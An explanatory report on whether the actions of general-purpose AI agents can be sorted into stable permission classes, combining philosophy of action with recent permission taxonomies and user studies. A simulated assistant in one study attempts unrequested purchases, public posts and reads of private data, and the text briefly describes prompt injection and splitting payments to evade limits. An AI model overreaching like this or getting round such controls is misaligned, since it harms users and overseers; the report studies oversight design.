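# Can the decisions of general-purpose AI agents be sorted into stable classes?

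## What is a decision class, and what would make one stable?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on the world. While a chatbot can explain an overdue invoice, an agent with access to a company's mail and bank account can find the invoice, pay it and write to the supplier. Each tool call is a request to run an operation and consists of a tool name and arguments, such as `send_email(recipient, body)` or `delete_file(path)`. The model chooses the tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software then runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next call.

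A general-purpose agent can take on work that its developers didn't anticipate, often in an open environment, one where nobody has fixed or fully knows in advance the tools, data and other actors. A chess program works in a closed environment, where the rules determine every legal move. An agent with access to a company's file system and the web encounters files that nobody described to it, sites that changed overnight and occasionally people who want to mislead it. Whoever deploys the agent must still decide beforehand what it may do on its own, and there are three broad ways to do that.

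A decision class is a set of decisions that a rule treats alike. The most familiar approach is enumeration, in which the deployer lists the classes and assigns each a treatment: allow, ask or deny. For example, the deployer might allow the agent to read files, require a person's approval for payments, and forbid changes to other people's passwords. Companies have long used similar lists of spending limits and sign-offs for their human staff. People can read and debate such a list before the agent acts, and software can check a tool call against it in milliseconds.

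An outcome-based limit restricts the effects an agent may bring about, whichever decisions lead to them. For example, "No customer data leaves the company" applies whether the data would go out in an email, a file upload or the text of a calendar invitation. The drawback is that someone has to predict or measure the effects, and some show up only after the agent has finished.

A capability-based limit restricts what an agent is able to do, either through its access or through its model's abilities. An agent without bank credentials cannot pay anyone, whatever its reasons. A model that never learned to write working attack code is of little use to an attacker, whatever tools it is given. The three approaches sometimes overlap. If a tool serves only one class of decisions, denying the class and removing the tool have much the same effect.

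Enumeration assumes that decisions fall into stable classes, an assumption the other two can partly do without. This report asks whether the decisions of general-purpose agents fall into such classes, but we need to state that question more precisely before any evidence can help answer it.

### Five tests

A classification is a function *c* that assigns a class *c(a, x)* to each case, where a case is an action *a* and the context *x* in which the agent takes it. The list then adds a function *t* that assigns a treatment to each class. Suppose each case also has a right treatment *r(a, x)*, the one that a well-informed person with authority over the task would choose. The list is correct for every case when *t(c(a, x)) = r(a, x)* throughout. Since *t* depends only on the class, this is possible only if all cases in the same class have the same right treatment.

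When a class breaks this condition, changing its treatment doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a class has 1,000 calls in a month, 30 of which would do harm. "Allow" lets through the 30 harmful calls (false negatives), while "deny" blocks the 970 harmless ones (false positives). "Ask" avoids both errors if the person answering is careful every time, but that person then has to sort all 1,000 calls, and the class determines only that they are asked.

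Two classifications satisfy the condition trivially. One puts every case in its own class, and the other has just three classes, "ought to be allowed", "ought to need approval" and "ought to be forbidden". Neither is useful, because anyone who could apply them would already know the answer. A useful classification has to rely on things that a person or a program can see before the action runs. A stable class is one that different judges apply in the same way and whose members call for the same treatment across contexts and over time. Five tests follow from this.

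1. Coverage of new cases. The function has to return a class for actions its authors never thought of. In a closed setting they can check this by going through the moves. In an open one they can add a catch-all class, usually with "ask" attached, and watch how much ends up in it. If half of all calls do, the list has left half of the decisions unsorted.

2. Agreement between judges. A function has one output for each input. If two competent people, or a person and a model, put the same action in the same context into different classes, then two classifications are in use under one name, and the agent's limits depend on who happens to be applying them.

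3. Uniform treatment within a class. This is the condition above: every member of the class calls for the same treatment.

4. Persistence across contexts and time. A class may be uniform in the office where its authors tried it and mixed in the next office, or in the same one a year later. Posting to an internal channel is routine until the company adds outside contractors to the channel. The tool and the class keep their names while the right treatment changes.

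5. Resistance to deliberate gaming. If a list lets small payments through and stops large ones, a thief who wants 10,000 euros asks for twenty payments of 500. The thief may be an insider, or a stranger who plants text in a web page to redirect the agent from its user's task, an attack known as prompt injection.

A change that improves a class on one test will probably make it worse on another. Almost anyone can agree on what belongs in "calls to the delete tool", so that class does well on test 2, but it does badly on test 3. "Deletions of data that somebody still needs" is far more uniform, but sensible people can disagree about who needs what, just as lawyers disagree about borderline cases of any general legal term.

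### What counts as one decision?

The function *c* takes an action as its input, which presumes that someone can say where one action ends and the next begins. Philosophers have disputed this since Elizabeth Anscombe described a man at a pump in *Intention* (1957). God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* explains that the man is pumping water into a house's drinking-water tank from a source that someone has contaminated with a slow poison. He moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the household, and the question is whether he performs four actions or one.

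Anscombe's answer is that the man performs one action. Pfeifer's *Actions and Other Events* (1989), which defends the same position, quotes her reasoning that, in these circumstances, moving the arm up and down simply *is* operating the pump, operating the pump is replenishing the supply, and so on up to the poisoning. The circumstances matter because the same movement at a clean well poisons nobody. Anscombe also held that an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the man's pumping may scare a nearby squirrel, which he does not do intentionally.

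The American philosopher Donald Davidson takes the same view in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. For Davidson he has done one thing, "of which four descriptions have been given". Each consequence of an action can supply a new description of it, which philosophers call the accordion effect. If flipping the switch alarmed the prowler, then the man alerted the prowler, and if the prowler runs off and breaks a leg, the description of what the man did can extend to include that too.

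New descriptions of a tool call can become true after it has run, which makes it difficult to write rules for agents. For example, an email sent on Monday as a reply to a customer may by Friday also be the disclosure that lost the company a contract. People care more about the later description, but a rule applied when the email is sent cannot use it.

Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, took the opposite view, that each description naming a different property picks out a different act. In *Action and Crime* (1994), he gives the example of Ned, whose piano playing puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Ned's playing caused Molly to wake, but his putting Dolly to sleep did not. If the two were the same act, they would have all their properties in common, so Goldman concludes that they are different acts. He also argues from the word "by". Ned puts Dolly to sleep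 by playing the piano, but he does not play the piano by putting Dolly to sleep. Since a relation that runs in only one direction cannot hold between a thing and itself, the two acts must be different.

Goldman arranges the resulting acts in a tree. The root is a basic act, one that a person does without doing anything else in order to do it, such as moving the fingers. The next act up is playing the piano, which the person does by moving the fingers. Two branches grow from that act, because the person puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly by playing.

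Both views have odd consequences. If every property makes a separate act, then a man who pumps water at noon while smiling seems to have pumped three times. Goldman's reply, which he gives for kisses, is that there is still only one instance of the type "pumping", alongside one instance of each more specific type. Davidson's view has a problem with timing. The man moved his hands before he poisoned anyone, so if the two acts are one, he moved his hands before he moved his hands. Davidson's defenders say the absurdity comes from the grammar of such sentences, and the debate continues.

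Goldman discusses how the law counts acts without having settled this dispute. The same legal system uses both a fine unit and a coarse one, depending on the purpose of the count. Someone who drives drunk, too fast and on the wrong side of the road has committed three offences in one stretch of driving, so prosecutors need a fine unit. Someone who throws one punch should not be punished for both battery and aggravated battery, so the rule against punishing a person twice requires a coarse one. One Pennsylvania court that wanted the coarse unit wrote "act, transaction, or episode", apparently unsure that "act" alone would convey it. Goldman proposes treating the coarse unit as the root of a tree, or the whole tree, and the fine acts as its parts.

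*Counting Actions* also argues that circumstances, not the concept of an action, determine how many actions someone has performed. Maher (2011), in *Action Individuation*, distinguishes actions by their normative role, meaning what licenses them and what they license. This is close to what a permission system needs, where a decision is whatever a permission attaches to. However, experiments by the philosopher Joseph Ulatowski suggest that people count acts differently depending on whether the outcome was morally good or bad. If reviewers of an agent's log do the same, they may disagree about how many decisions it contains before they start classifying them, which would put test 2 (agreement) at risk.

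At least four units of an agent's work could be classified. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a supplier's bill. The agent reads the bill in an email, copies the account number, calls `pay(account, amount)` and sends a confirmation. A rule could apply to a single argument, such as the account number, and consider its provenance, the record of whether it came from the user's own address book or from an email that anyone could have sent. It could apply to the whole call, which is a payment of a certain size. It could apply to a sequence of calls, because reading a confidential file and writing to an outsider may each be routine, but doing one after the other is a leak. Or it could apply to the whole task and consider authorisation, meaning what the user has permitted the agent to do in that task. A forged bill changes one argument but not the tool name, so a rule based only on the tool name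 cannot distinguish an honest payment from a fraudulent one.

In Goldman's tree, the tool call is the root, and the higher levels describe what the agent does by making that call. For example, the agent deletes a file by making the call, destroys the only record of a sale by deleting the file, and may break a court's order by destroying the record. Software can read the tool call exactly, and judges classifying it will rarely disagree. But whether the action is harmful depends mostly on the higher levels, whose descriptions rely on facts that the call doesn't contain. Anyone who draws up a list of classes has to choose which level to classify, and usually does so without realizing it.

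### Natural kinds and classes drawn for a purpose

A stable class might have to be a natural kind, a group whose members belong together whether or not anyone groups them. Copper is a standard example. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that the next piece will too. The philosopher Nelson Goodman contrasted this with finding that one man in a room is a third son, which is no evidence that the other men there are. A predicate is *projectible* if observed cases of it are evidence about new ones, and Goodman showed how hard it is to say which predicates are projectible.

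The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* lays out the argument. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two imply different colours for the first emerald examined after *t*. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the colours swapped) would also need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that the form of the words doesn't separate good predicates from bad. He favoured "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions, which he called entrenchment.

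Permission lists rely on the same kind of inference. Suppose an agent has edited files in a project folder 500 times without harm, and its owner changes "edits in the project folder" from "ask" to "allow". Those 500 edits were also all made before anyone stored live passwords in the folder. The log supports both descriptions equally, but only the first covers edits made after the passwords are added. Classes such as "payments" and "deletions" are well entrenched, which is some reason to prefer them to stranger groupings. But their record comes mostly from human clerks and single-purpose programs, and how much of it carries over to an agent is an open question.

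Limits on agents do not need to be based on natural kinds. Goodman's favourite example of a grouping made by people was the Big Dipper, whose stars belong together only because somebody picked them out and named them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that this may be true of the Dipper, but its stars are stars whatever anyone calls them. A grouping like the Dipper is still good enough for a rule-maker, because people can agree on which stars are in it and use it to find north. The legal class "adult" works in the same way. Nothing happens to a person at midnight on their eighteenth birthday, but officials apply the line almost without dispute, and the law gets by with it even though it excludes some mature seventeen-year-olds.

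Decision classes therefore need to pass the five tests only well enough for the purpose, and they need not match any division in nature. But while the next piece of copper conducts because it is copper, the next member of a class drawn up for an office in Leeds has no such reason to behave like the earlier ones. This makes test 1 (coverage) and test 4 (persistence) the main concerns when the class is used somewhere new.

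### Deleting a file

Whether an agent should call `delete_file("/projects/q3/data.csv")` depends on what the file is. If it is scratch data that a program can regenerate in a minute, the agent should go ahead. If it is the only copy of a quarter's sales figures, the agent should ask its user. If it belongs to a colleague, the agent should ask the colleague, because the user's approval is not enough. If it is under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve material relevant to a lawsuit, the agent should not delete it, no matter who approves.

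The call has the same name and argument in all four cases. A classification based only on the call must put them in one class, but they need three different treatments, so the class clearly fails test 3 (uniform treatment).

The natural way to repair the class is to split it by features of the context, such as whether the file is scratch data, whether it is the only copy, whether it belongs to someone else, and whether it is under a hold. These four yes-or-no features give up to 16 cells, and *k* features give up to 2^*k*. Ten features can therefore give 1,024 cells, and twenty can give more than a million.

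Those figures overstate the difficulty if the features combine simply. Here they nearly do, and five lines cover all sixteen cells:

| Situation | Treatment | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| Under a legal hold | deny | 8 |
| No hold, someone else's file | ask the owner | 4 |
| No hold, user's own, scratch data | allow | 2 |
| No hold, user's own, not scratch, only copy | ask the user | 1 |
| No hold, user's own, not scratch, other copies exist | allow | 1 |

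A list like this grows roughly in step with the number of features, and people can read it. It works because a legal hold settles the matter whatever the other answers are. But a new feature can change how the existing ones count. Suppose the file holds a customer's personal data and the customer has exercised a legal right to have it erased. Being the only copy is then no longer a reason to keep the file, and if other copies exist, deleting this one is not enough. If there is also a legal hold, two duties conflict and the question should go to a lawyer. Each such interaction splits a line of the table, and nobody can tell how many there are without going through the cells.

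Checking each combination of features takes evidence. If an organisation has logged 5,000 deletions and they spread evenly over 1,024 cells, each cell holds about five. Real logs spread very unevenly, so many cells would be empty, and the rare combinations are the ones that most need checking. The features must also be judged correctly. If a judge, human or machine, gets each of ten features right 97 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right in only about 74 per cent of cases (0.97 to the tenth power). Many of those errors would not change how a case is treated, but finer classes still gain uniformity at the expense of some agreement. A rule also cannot branch on a fact that the system doesn't record, such as a legal hold that exists only in an email from the company's lawyers.

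Splitting the class also fails to catch actions that destroy data without calling the delete tool. An agent can call `write_file` on the same path with empty contents, or move the file to a folder that the system clears every night. Either way, the figures are gone and the log shows no call to the delete tool. The list-maker can widen the class to "any call that makes data unrecoverable", which covers both cases. But that description is higher up Goldman's tree, and software can no longer tell from the call whether it applies.

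We can also never know whether the list of features is complete. The four questions above don't cover folders that sync with other people's machines, where deleting a file on one laptop removes it from thirty. Someone will add a question about syncing after the first accident, and a scheme with ten features and 1,024 cells will then have eleven features and 2,048 cells.

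## Which lists of decision classes have been proposed for AI agents?

The five-line table for deleting files covers one operation in one office. Other people have drawn up lists, mostly in 2026, that cover many operations and workplaces. These include four consequence categories in plain language, the block rules of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and seven classes of authority for pricing insurance. The criteria differ, but in nearly all the lists they include at some point whether anyone can undo the action.

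### Reversibility

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose twelve decision classes for agents in banks, insurers and similar firms. Hsu is a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, the US official who supervises national banks.

| Class | Examples | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | query transactions, search policies | not applicable |
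| A2 Analyse | score, simulate | not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | emails, code, memos | fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend | suggest how to resolve a case | fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | add case notes, open a pull request | reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | merge code, close a case | semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | notify a customer, publish | hard to reverse |
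| A8 Transact within bounds | block a card, trade within a cancellation window | partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | release a wire transfer | irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | report suspicious activity | irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | alter permissions, deploy to production | irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 Delegate | create sub-agents, give another agent credentials | amplifying |

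For each agent, the firm records which classes the agent may carry out. The classes are ordered only partly by reversibility. Permissions rank above transfers, even though an administrator can often restore altered permissions in a minute and a settled wire transfer may be gone for good. This is because an agent that widens its own access can then do more of everything else. Reading ranks lowest because the table leaves out data leaks. The agent's profile covers data sensitivity elsewhere.

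Nobody has tested these classes yet. Hsu and colleagues plan to have different reviewers classify the same deployments, and they list the consistency of such reviews as an open research question. They also expect borderline cases to take up committee time.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify 536 tools by reversibility alone, on a scale from R0 to R4. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. An action counts as R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 allows a small lasting difference that the user accepts. Deliberately sending something to an outsider is R4, even if the sender can delete the message. Any call that the software doesn't recognise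 is also R4.

Even with a single principle, the labels are hard to reproduce. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the original labels, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Waghmare and Sufi don't present this as a measure of accuracy or independent agreement, since one of them did the review with an AI's help. Some of the differences depended on whether to count outsiders who might see the change, and others on who would be able to reverse it. Toolmakers attach hints to MCP tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", and when Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their scale, 118 of 481 tools fell into a different class.

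Actions can also stop being reversible over time, so one that starts as R1 may not stay R1. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased what another person had written since.

### Tools and their arguments

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, classifies tools rather than individual calls. It divides 177,436 public MCP tools into perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something). It also separates narrow tools from general ones and estimates the stakes from the occupations that each tool supports. This works for monitoring a market, which is Stein's purpose, but less well as a permission list, because one click by a tool that operates a browser may open a menu and the next may send a payment. General tools that operate a browser or a whole computer drove a rise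 in action tools' share of total use, measured by downloads, from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) sorts tool calls into four tiers to help a small model running locally decide when to hand a step to a larger model. R0 covers reading, and R1 covers minor changes that the user can reverse, such as renaming a file in their own workspace. R2 covers changes that outsiders can see or that affect money or privacy, such as emailing someone outside the company. R3 covers actions that are destructive or difficult to reverse. The tier depends on the arguments as well as the tool, so a narrow read can be R0 while a bulk export through the same tool ranks higher.

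Younesi calls the tiers a research annotation, not a security standard, and reports no test of whether a second person would assign the same tiers. A test of whether the tiers help the smaller model was inconclusive. On 52 tasks, with the same share of steps going to the larger model, the system succeeded 82.7 per cent of the time both with and without the risk information. It took wrong risky actions in 3.8 per cent of steps with the information and 5.8 per cent without it, a difference of one step.

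Sometimes even a call's arguments are not enough to classify it. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the harm from attacks on agents on a scale that runs up to L5. Sending an email is L3 or L4 depending on whether a recipient is external, which software can read from the call. Cancelling a calendar event is also L3 or L4, but the software has to look up the event to see who was invited.

### Commands as the agent issues them

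Two other lists come from software that checks an agent's actions while it runs. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) addresses the problem that one action can take many forms. For example, an agent can publish code by typing `git push origin main`, by wrapping that command in another, or by clicking a button in a browser. CAVA translates each form into a standard record of the operation, its target, the systems it touches and whether it is reversible. It then assigns the action to one of nine classes according to its consequence: observation, build and preparation, deployment, infrastructure change, database mutation, identity and authority, payment, data boundary (such as exports and public sharing), and settlement on a blockchain. Observation is usually allowed, deployment needs approval, and high-impact changes to identity need approval from two people. Each approval is tied to the exact record, so it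 lapses if the agent changes the target.

Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios, expanded into 384 variants, and it scored perfectly on all nine measures. A simple rule that matched the literal text scored zero on seven of them. However, Wang wrote the scenarios and describes a commercial product built on CAVA. The tests mainly show that the software can recognise a reworded command, which makes it harder to game, but not that all deployments need the same treatment.

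Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, uses eleven action types, five risk levels from "none" to "critical", and four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. The types are mostly technical, such as "file delete" or "network request", and a command's type does little to determine its verdict. For example, two of Yang's test commands delete everything in a folder. The one that removes a project's downloaded packages, which a program can fetch again, is labelled "allow", and the one that wipes the whole disk is labelled "block".

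Yang labelled 300 scenarios using a written rubric, and the software gave the expected verdict in 95.0 per cent of them and the expected risk level in 73.7 per cent. About half of the risk-level errors were between "high" and "critical", a boundary that Yang considers subjective even for people. Nobody else labelled the scenarios, so the figures measure agreement with Yang. In another test, an AI model reviewed whatever the rules had not blocked. The share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 5.4 to 0.8 per cent, but false positives rose from 2.3 to 9.0 per cent. Some of the false positives were routine commands on test systems, which the model flagged because it had no information about the company's policies or which systems were live.

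### Ambiguity and the user's role

MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from a management research centre, adds a consideration that the technical lists lack. Besides risk, it uses ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer. This gives four types of decision, which the briefing illustrates with the telecoms company One New Zealand:

- Routine decisions have clear answers and low risk, such as grouping customers for a marketing campaign. The company automates them.
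- Consequential decisions have clear answers but costly errors, such as upgrading a customer's plan. The company lets agents act within guardrails, and people handle the exceptions.
- Exploratory decisions are open-ended but low-risk, such as drafting campaign ideas. People work with the agent and choose from what it produces.
- Strategic decisions are both open-ended and risky, such as balancing demand against capacity in the network. People lead, with the agent's analysis to help them.

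The briefing draws on 30 interviews at nine companies and does not test whether two managers would put the same decision in the same category. Its own example also shows a decision moving between categories. Marketing teams at One New Zealand are turning their content drafting into campaigns that agents run from end to end, which the researchers describe as a shift from exploratory to strategic.

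The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, at level 2 a collaborator who shares it, and at level 3 a consultant whom the agent asks for advice. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or before it does something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer who can watch the agent and switch it off. A developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent at any of these levels.

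The levels still require a list, because somebody has to tell a level 4 agent which actions are consequential. The essay concedes that this may be hard to determine reliably. It proposes that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum level and that evaluators measure how much help the agent needs, but reports no trial of either idea. Hsu and colleagues also define autonomy tiers and add a useful safeguard. An agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest if the logs show that people approve everything by reflex.

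### Where the lists cut differently

Five considerations recur across the lists: whether anyone can undo the action, whom it affects, how sensitive the data are, whether money moves, and whether the agent gains power. The lists weight these so differently that they sometimes rank the same two actions in opposite orders. Younesi ranks permanently deleting a file (R3) above sharing one with an outsider (R2), while *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* ranks sharing a file (L5) above deleting one (L3). Either order is reasonable, depending on whether the main worry is lost work or data theft.

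The lists also disagree about sensitive data. An agent that copies out every customer record is only reading, so it stays in A1, the lowest of the financial classes, unless someone also considers the separate note on data sensitivity. Younesi would move a bulk export up to R2 or R3 because of its wider reach. For money, Hsu and colleagues separate transactions that can still be cancelled from those that can't. Wang puts charges, refunds and transfers in one class, and Yang's rubric has no step for money. The top two financial classes cover gains in the agent's own power, which don't appear in Younesi's tiers, where the examples come from calendars, email and files.

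Younesi's list and Waghmare and Sufi's list also use the same labels for different classes. An email to an outsider is R2 in the first and R4 in the second, so a company that combined the lists by matching labels would put the same email in two classes.

### Merging a code change that triggers a release

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to change a company's shared code. It now calls `merge_pull_request(482)` to add the fix to the main version. The company's systems automatically send every such merge to customers as a public release a few minutes later, but nothing in the call indicates this.

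None of the authors works through this case, so the classes below apply their definitions to it.

| List | Merge alone | Merge and release | Treatment if the release counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | A6 | A7 and A11 | whatever the firm has set for those classes |
| Wang | not among the examples | deployment | a person approves this exact action |
| Yang | none or low | high or critical | block |
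| Younesi | R1 | R2 or R3 | more likely to go to a larger model |
| Waghmare and Sufi | possibly R1 | R4 | ask |
| MIT CISR | routine | consequential or strategic | act within guardrails, or a person leads |

Under the financial classes, a firm that permits A6 and prohibits A7 and A11 has both permitted and prohibited this call. Hsu and colleagues provide for composite actions, but they mean several agents combining their steps, not a merge that triggers other software. The conflict can't arise in their example of a coding agent, because that agent may open pull requests but not merge or deploy.

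Yang's rubric can produce three of the four verdicts for the merge. The judge first decides whether anyone can undo the effect without outside help such as backups. A judge who considers only the code says yes, because a second change can remove the fix, and if the merge also counts as local to the project, the verdict is "allow". A judge who considers customers who have already installed the release says no, which sets the risk to at least "high" and the verdict to "block". If a third judge finds the merge reversible but its reach external, the steps may conflict, in which case the verdict is "review". The running software is more permissive, since by default it allows any call that matches none of its rules or risk patterns.

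Waghmare and Sufi come closest to anticipating the problem. They state that a saved copy of a file cannot justify a lower class for any automation the action triggers or anything it discloses. Under the MIT CISR matrix, the content of the change also matters. Correcting a spelling mistake may stay routine even when the correction is made public, but a new way of calculating customers' bills does not.

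Much of the spread comes from whether the judge knows what a merge sets off. In Goldman's terms, the agent publishes software by merging code, and the lists can be applied to either the merge or the publication. If an engineer turns on automatic releases, the same merge call then belongs in a different class. Wang acknowledges this kind of gap, listing single commands that contain several actions and severity that depends on business context.

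Judges who all know about the release could still disagree about whether to block the merge, ask a person, consult a larger model or let the agent continue within guardrails. Some of that disagreement arises because Younesi is trying to save on computing, while Yang is trying to prevent damage.

### The case for lists

A company that knows its own systems can handle the merge with a one-line rule that treats any merge to the main version of that repository as a release. A general list can't include that rule, because in many other companies a merge doesn't release anything. This is the best argument for lists in narrow domains, where the people who write the rule also know the facts it depends on.

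Hsu and colleagues rely on this kind of narrowness. Each of their profiles covers one agent, with a particular model, set of tools and credentials, doing one kind of work, such as sorting alerts about possible money laundering. In their examples, a profile lasts for a month or until something material changes, whichever comes first, so a class only has to stay uniform until the next review.

Lists are also easy to audit. The action classes correspond to records that banks already keep of who may open which system and approve which payment. If a profile prohibits moving funds but the agent's credentials allow it, an examiner can find the mismatch without watching the agent work or understanding its model. The bank's risk committee can settle each entry in advance, in terms that its regulator also uses. Deciding in advance matters more as the number of agents grows. BNY, an American bank, reports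 that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, and a bank of that size can't discuss every tool call.

But the approach is hard to apply to such platforms, because staff use them for all kinds of work and the available tools can differ between sessions. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a single profile for a whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything". They propose a ceiling instead, with software that makes certain classes of action unavailable in every session, whatever the task.

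## Do people and models put the same action in the same class?

Few of the people who drew up these lists have checked whether others would sort actions the same way. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports two relevant studies. In the first, people and a model sorted tools into classes. In the second, members of the public used four such classes to control a simulated assistant.

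### Labelling the tools

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and picked 120 to be labeled, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labeled each tool with every action type that applied, from a list of ten that included read, delete, send and spend. They also recorded whether the tool handles sensitive data, such as health or financial records, and whether it affects anything outside the user's own environment. They based their labels only on the tool's name, its description and the list of arguments it accepts.

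A raw percentage is a poor measure of how well such judges agree. Suppose two judges each call 90 per cent of tools harmless, at random. They will still agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)*

Here *P_o* is the observed share of agreements and *P_e* is the share expected by chance. If the two judges agreed on 91 per cent of tools, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Cohen's kappa is for two judges and Fleiss' kappa is for more. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreements instead, as *α = 1 − D_o / D_e*, where *D_o* is the observed disagreement and *D_e* is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha also works when some labels are missing, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and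 a negative value means that the judges disagree systematically. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cites Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667 for drawing even tentative conclusions.

Yan's three labellers scored well above that, with an alpha of 0.88 for action types and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for sensitivity and outside effects. People who share a set of definitions can evidently agree on what a tool does, even when some tools are hard to classify.

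Yan then gave the definitions to an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, refined its instructions on 20 of the tools and tested it on the other 100. The model matched people's full set of action types for 69.0 per cent of those tools and their main action for 90.0 per cent. The gap comes from secondary labels, and missing one can make a rule fail. If a calendar tool creates events and also emails the guests, a model that labels it only "create" has the main action right, but a rule against sending messages won't block the emails. Across all 120 tools, a simple search for action words was closer to the model on the main action (78.3 per cent against 90.0) than on the full set (43.3 per cent against 72.5).

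Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten clear tools and ten difficult ones. The labels for the clear tools never changed, but five of the difficult tools received different action labels in different runs. Tools whose labels changed generally got lower confidence scores, but this gave little protection because only 3 of the 120 tools scored below the level at which Yan's software asks the user.

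To see how such errors would affect a user's limits, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each action type. The rules missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. The test set was deliberately awkward, so a typical set of tools would probably produce fewer errors. But the test didn't include misleading descriptions, and anyone can publish an MCP tool with one. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

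All these labels describe tools, not individual calls. An email tool is labelled "send" whether the next message goes to the user's roommate or to a thief, so high agreement on the label doesn't show whether the two messages deserve the same treatment. The problem is worst for general tools, and judges also find it harder to agree on which tools are general. In Stein's comparison, people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts in 81 per cent of cases (kappa 0.7), but on whether it is narrow or general in only 72 per cent (kappa 0.3).

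### Setting rules for a day that hasn't happened yet

Yan's second study had 113 participants, all US residents from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and Yan calls the other seven "overreach" because nobody had asked for them.

The participants worked under three permission designs. One group of 34 approved or refused each action. A second group of 44 decided only the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before the day began. Yan assigned the actions to categories by hand, so the labelling errors described above did not affect the results.

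| Category | Required by the task | Overreach | Chose "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | book a $35 ride to the airport | buy $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass | 31 of 35 |
| Send or publish | reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; invite a colleague to a meeting | phone the airport; post publicly about the trip | 31 of 35 |
| Delete | bin a promotional email; delete a duplicate itinerary | permanently delete an old work timesheet | 29 of 35 |
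| Access private information | none | read bank transactions; read private messages | 23 of 35 |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection. People who set them blocked 40 per cent of the overreach, compared with 60 per cent for those who approved each action and 54 per cent for those who had a model's help. After adjustment for the action and its place in the day, the gap between standing rules and approval of each action was 20.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the model-assisted group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut interruptions from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

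The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Together, the 35 participants who set rules faced 245 instances of overreach. "Ask" rules sent 199 of these to the participant, who approved 133. "Allow" rules let 15 through, and "never" rules stopped 31. Participants therefore approved, at the moment of action, nine-tenths of the overreach that went ahead.

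Participants may have chosen "ask" so often because the categories mixed actions they wanted with actions they didn't. If someone wants only what the tasks require, "allow" on spending lets the assistant buy a lounge pass, and "never" leaves them without a ride to the airport. Yan has some direct evidence for this explanation. Before setting any rules, participants judged two examples from each category, and in 66 of 140 cases the same person gave the two examples different answers. In 53 of those 66 cases, they then chose "ask" as the rule for the category.

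But people also chose "ask" when a firmer rule would have suited them. In 22 cases, someone answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases. The private-information category contained only overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate actions, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They could not have known that in advance, so it was reasonable to leave room to allow some actions.

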